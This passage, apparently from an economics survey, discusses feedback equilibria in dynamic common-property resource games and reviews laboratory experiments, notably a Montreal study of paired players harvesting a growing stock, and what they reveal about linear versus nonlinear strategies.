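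With a growth rate of $k=1$, a discount rate of 0.1, and a price net of cost equal to 1 minus total output, the linear equilibrium has a steady state of 0.29. Fujiwara's rule touches the line where harvest equals natural growth at a stock of 0.47. Near that point, firms following the rule harvest slightly less than natural growth on both sides, so a lower stock rises to 0.47, but a stock slightly above it keeps rising. Lambertini and Mantovani therefore call this solution unstable. They also find infinitely many nonlinear solutions with stable steady states between 0.29 and 0.47, which the firms can reach if the initial stock is low enough. Instability thus rules out only the end point at 0.47.

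The difference affects predictions about the resource. *Feedback equilibria in a dynamic renewable resource oligopoly* (Lambertini and Mantovani, 2013) analyzes a version with more firms and shows that the steady-state stock shrinks as the number of firms grows, eventually reaching zero. With the numbers above, exhausting the resource takes at least five firms in the linear equilibrium and at least ten under the rule at the tangency point.

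Stability here means that the stock returns to its steady state while the firms keep their rules. It does not mean that firms would learn those rules or return to them after trying others. The linear equilibrium can also lack this second kind of stability. In Bressan and Wang's example, repeated best replies move away from it after a small nonlinear disturbance.

### A shared resource in the laboratory

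Experiments can show what people do when several equilibria are available. The most direct evidence comes from Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun (2017), in *An experimental study of a common property renewable resource game*. Their working paper, Benchekroun, Engle-Warnick and Tasneem (2014), in *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, describes the design in detail. Two players harvest a stock $S$ that grows by 7% a second:

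$$\dot S=0.07\,S-q_1-q_2 .$$

A player who harvests at the rate $q_i$ earns $q_i-\tfrac12q_i^2$ per second, which is highest at $q_i=1$. The discount rate is 0.5% per second. In the linear equilibrium, each player harvests nothing when the stock $S$ is below 6.3, $0.045S-0.286$ when it is between 6.3 and 28.6, and 1 when it is higher. The stock settles at 28.6, where both players can harvest at the ideal rate forever. The nonlinear equilibria are more aggressive and lead to smaller stocks. This is the reverse of the pollution game, where the best nonlinear equilibria improve on the linear one.

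The experiment took place in Montreal with 134 people in 67 pairs. Thirty-three pairs started from a stock of 7 and thirty-four from a stock of 14. To qualify, each person had to show, playing alone, that they could steer the stock to given levels. Another 25 people failed this test and went home. Participants then played ten games, six of them for pay. They could change their harvest at any moment with a slider, and they saw the stock, its growth and the other player's harvest. A game lasted up to four minutes, after which the computer added the payoff from continuing at the final rates forever.

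In the last game, 25 of the 67 pairs reached a stock large enough for both to harvest at the ideal rate, nine ran the stock down to zero, and the other 33 ended in between. Across all paid games, the steady states clustered around two levels of total harvest, the ideal level of 2 and a level near 1. The published article reports that 19% of play ended at the linear equilibrium's steady state and 41.5% of games ended at a steady state within the range of the nonlinear equilibria.

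The larger figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nonlinear equilibria can support a very wide range of final stocks. By the model's formulas, they can support any final stock between about 3.2 and 28.6 if the game starts at 7, and between about 11.4 and 28.6 if it starts at 14. Many pairs would end in this range without following an equilibrium rule. Tasneem and colleagues conclude only that nonlinear equilibria "cannot be ruled out as irrelevant on behavioral grounds".

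### The rules that people used

The working paper also estimated a rule for each of the 804 combinations of player and paid game. The starting model related the harvest to the stock, the squared stock, both players' previous harvests and the time elapsed. A program then dropped the variables that did not improve the fit.

| Estimated rule | Share of all rules | Average total harvest at the steady state |
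|---|---|---|
| Linear in the stock | 28% | 1.29 |
| With a squared term in the stock | 58% | 1.41 |
| No dependence on the stock | 14% | 1.70 |

These labels describe the shape of a fitted curve and don't identify equilibrium strategies. The total harvest would settle at 2 in the linear equilibrium, well above the average of 1.29 for people whose rules were linear in the stock. About half of all estimated rules also responded to the other player's last harvest, and more than half responded to the time elapsed. Players with such rules were not using pure state-feedback strategies, linear or nonlinear.

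People whose harvest did not depend smoothly on the stock did best. They typically harvested little or nothing until the stock had grown, then switched to a constant rate. In the ideal form of this rule, both players wait while the stock grows from 7 to 28.6. This takes 20 seconds, whereas in the linear equilibrium the stock takes more than 200 seconds to come close to that level. Each player earns a discounted total of 90.4 under the waiting rule, compared with 89.5 in the linear equilibrium and 91.8 under full cooperation. The waiting rule is not an equilibrium, because a player would gain by harvesting while the other waits.

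Starting the players on the path of a different equilibrium did not measurably change their behavior, but doubling the starting stock did. Benchekroun and colleagues see this as fairly strong evidence for nonlinear strategies. A stock of 14 rules out the most aggressive nonlinear equilibria but leaves the linear one in place. Average total harvest at the steady state rose from 1.30 to 1.52 among players whose rules had a squared term, while the change among players with linear rules was not statistically significant. However, a larger starting stock also gives careless players more time to correct their mistakes before the resource collapses, so one would expect some improvement even if nobody played an equilibrium.

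According to the working paper's review, Vespa found in 2011 that strategies based on the current state described behaviour well in a discrete-time resource game with few available actions. In a 2010 experiment by Janssen and colleagues, participants could communicate, and groups often agreed to wait for the resource to grow before harvesting, so a simple threshold was evidently not too hard to agree on. *Continuous Versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments* (2022) compared continuous-time and discrete-time versions of an LQ resource game. It detected a difference in behaviour when people played in pairs but not when they played alone, so results from continuous-time games may not carry over to discrete-time games.

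These results do not distinguish a preference for linear rules from a preference for good outcomes. In the Montreal game, the linear equilibrium has both the simplest formula and the best steady state of any equilibrium, so a pair that ended at 28.6 may have been drawn there by either feature. In the climate game, the linear equilibrium is the worst of the symmetric equilibria with a continuous value function, so an experiment with that game would force participants to choose between the simple rule and a better outcome. The experiment would be especially informative if some pairs could talk beforehand and others could not.
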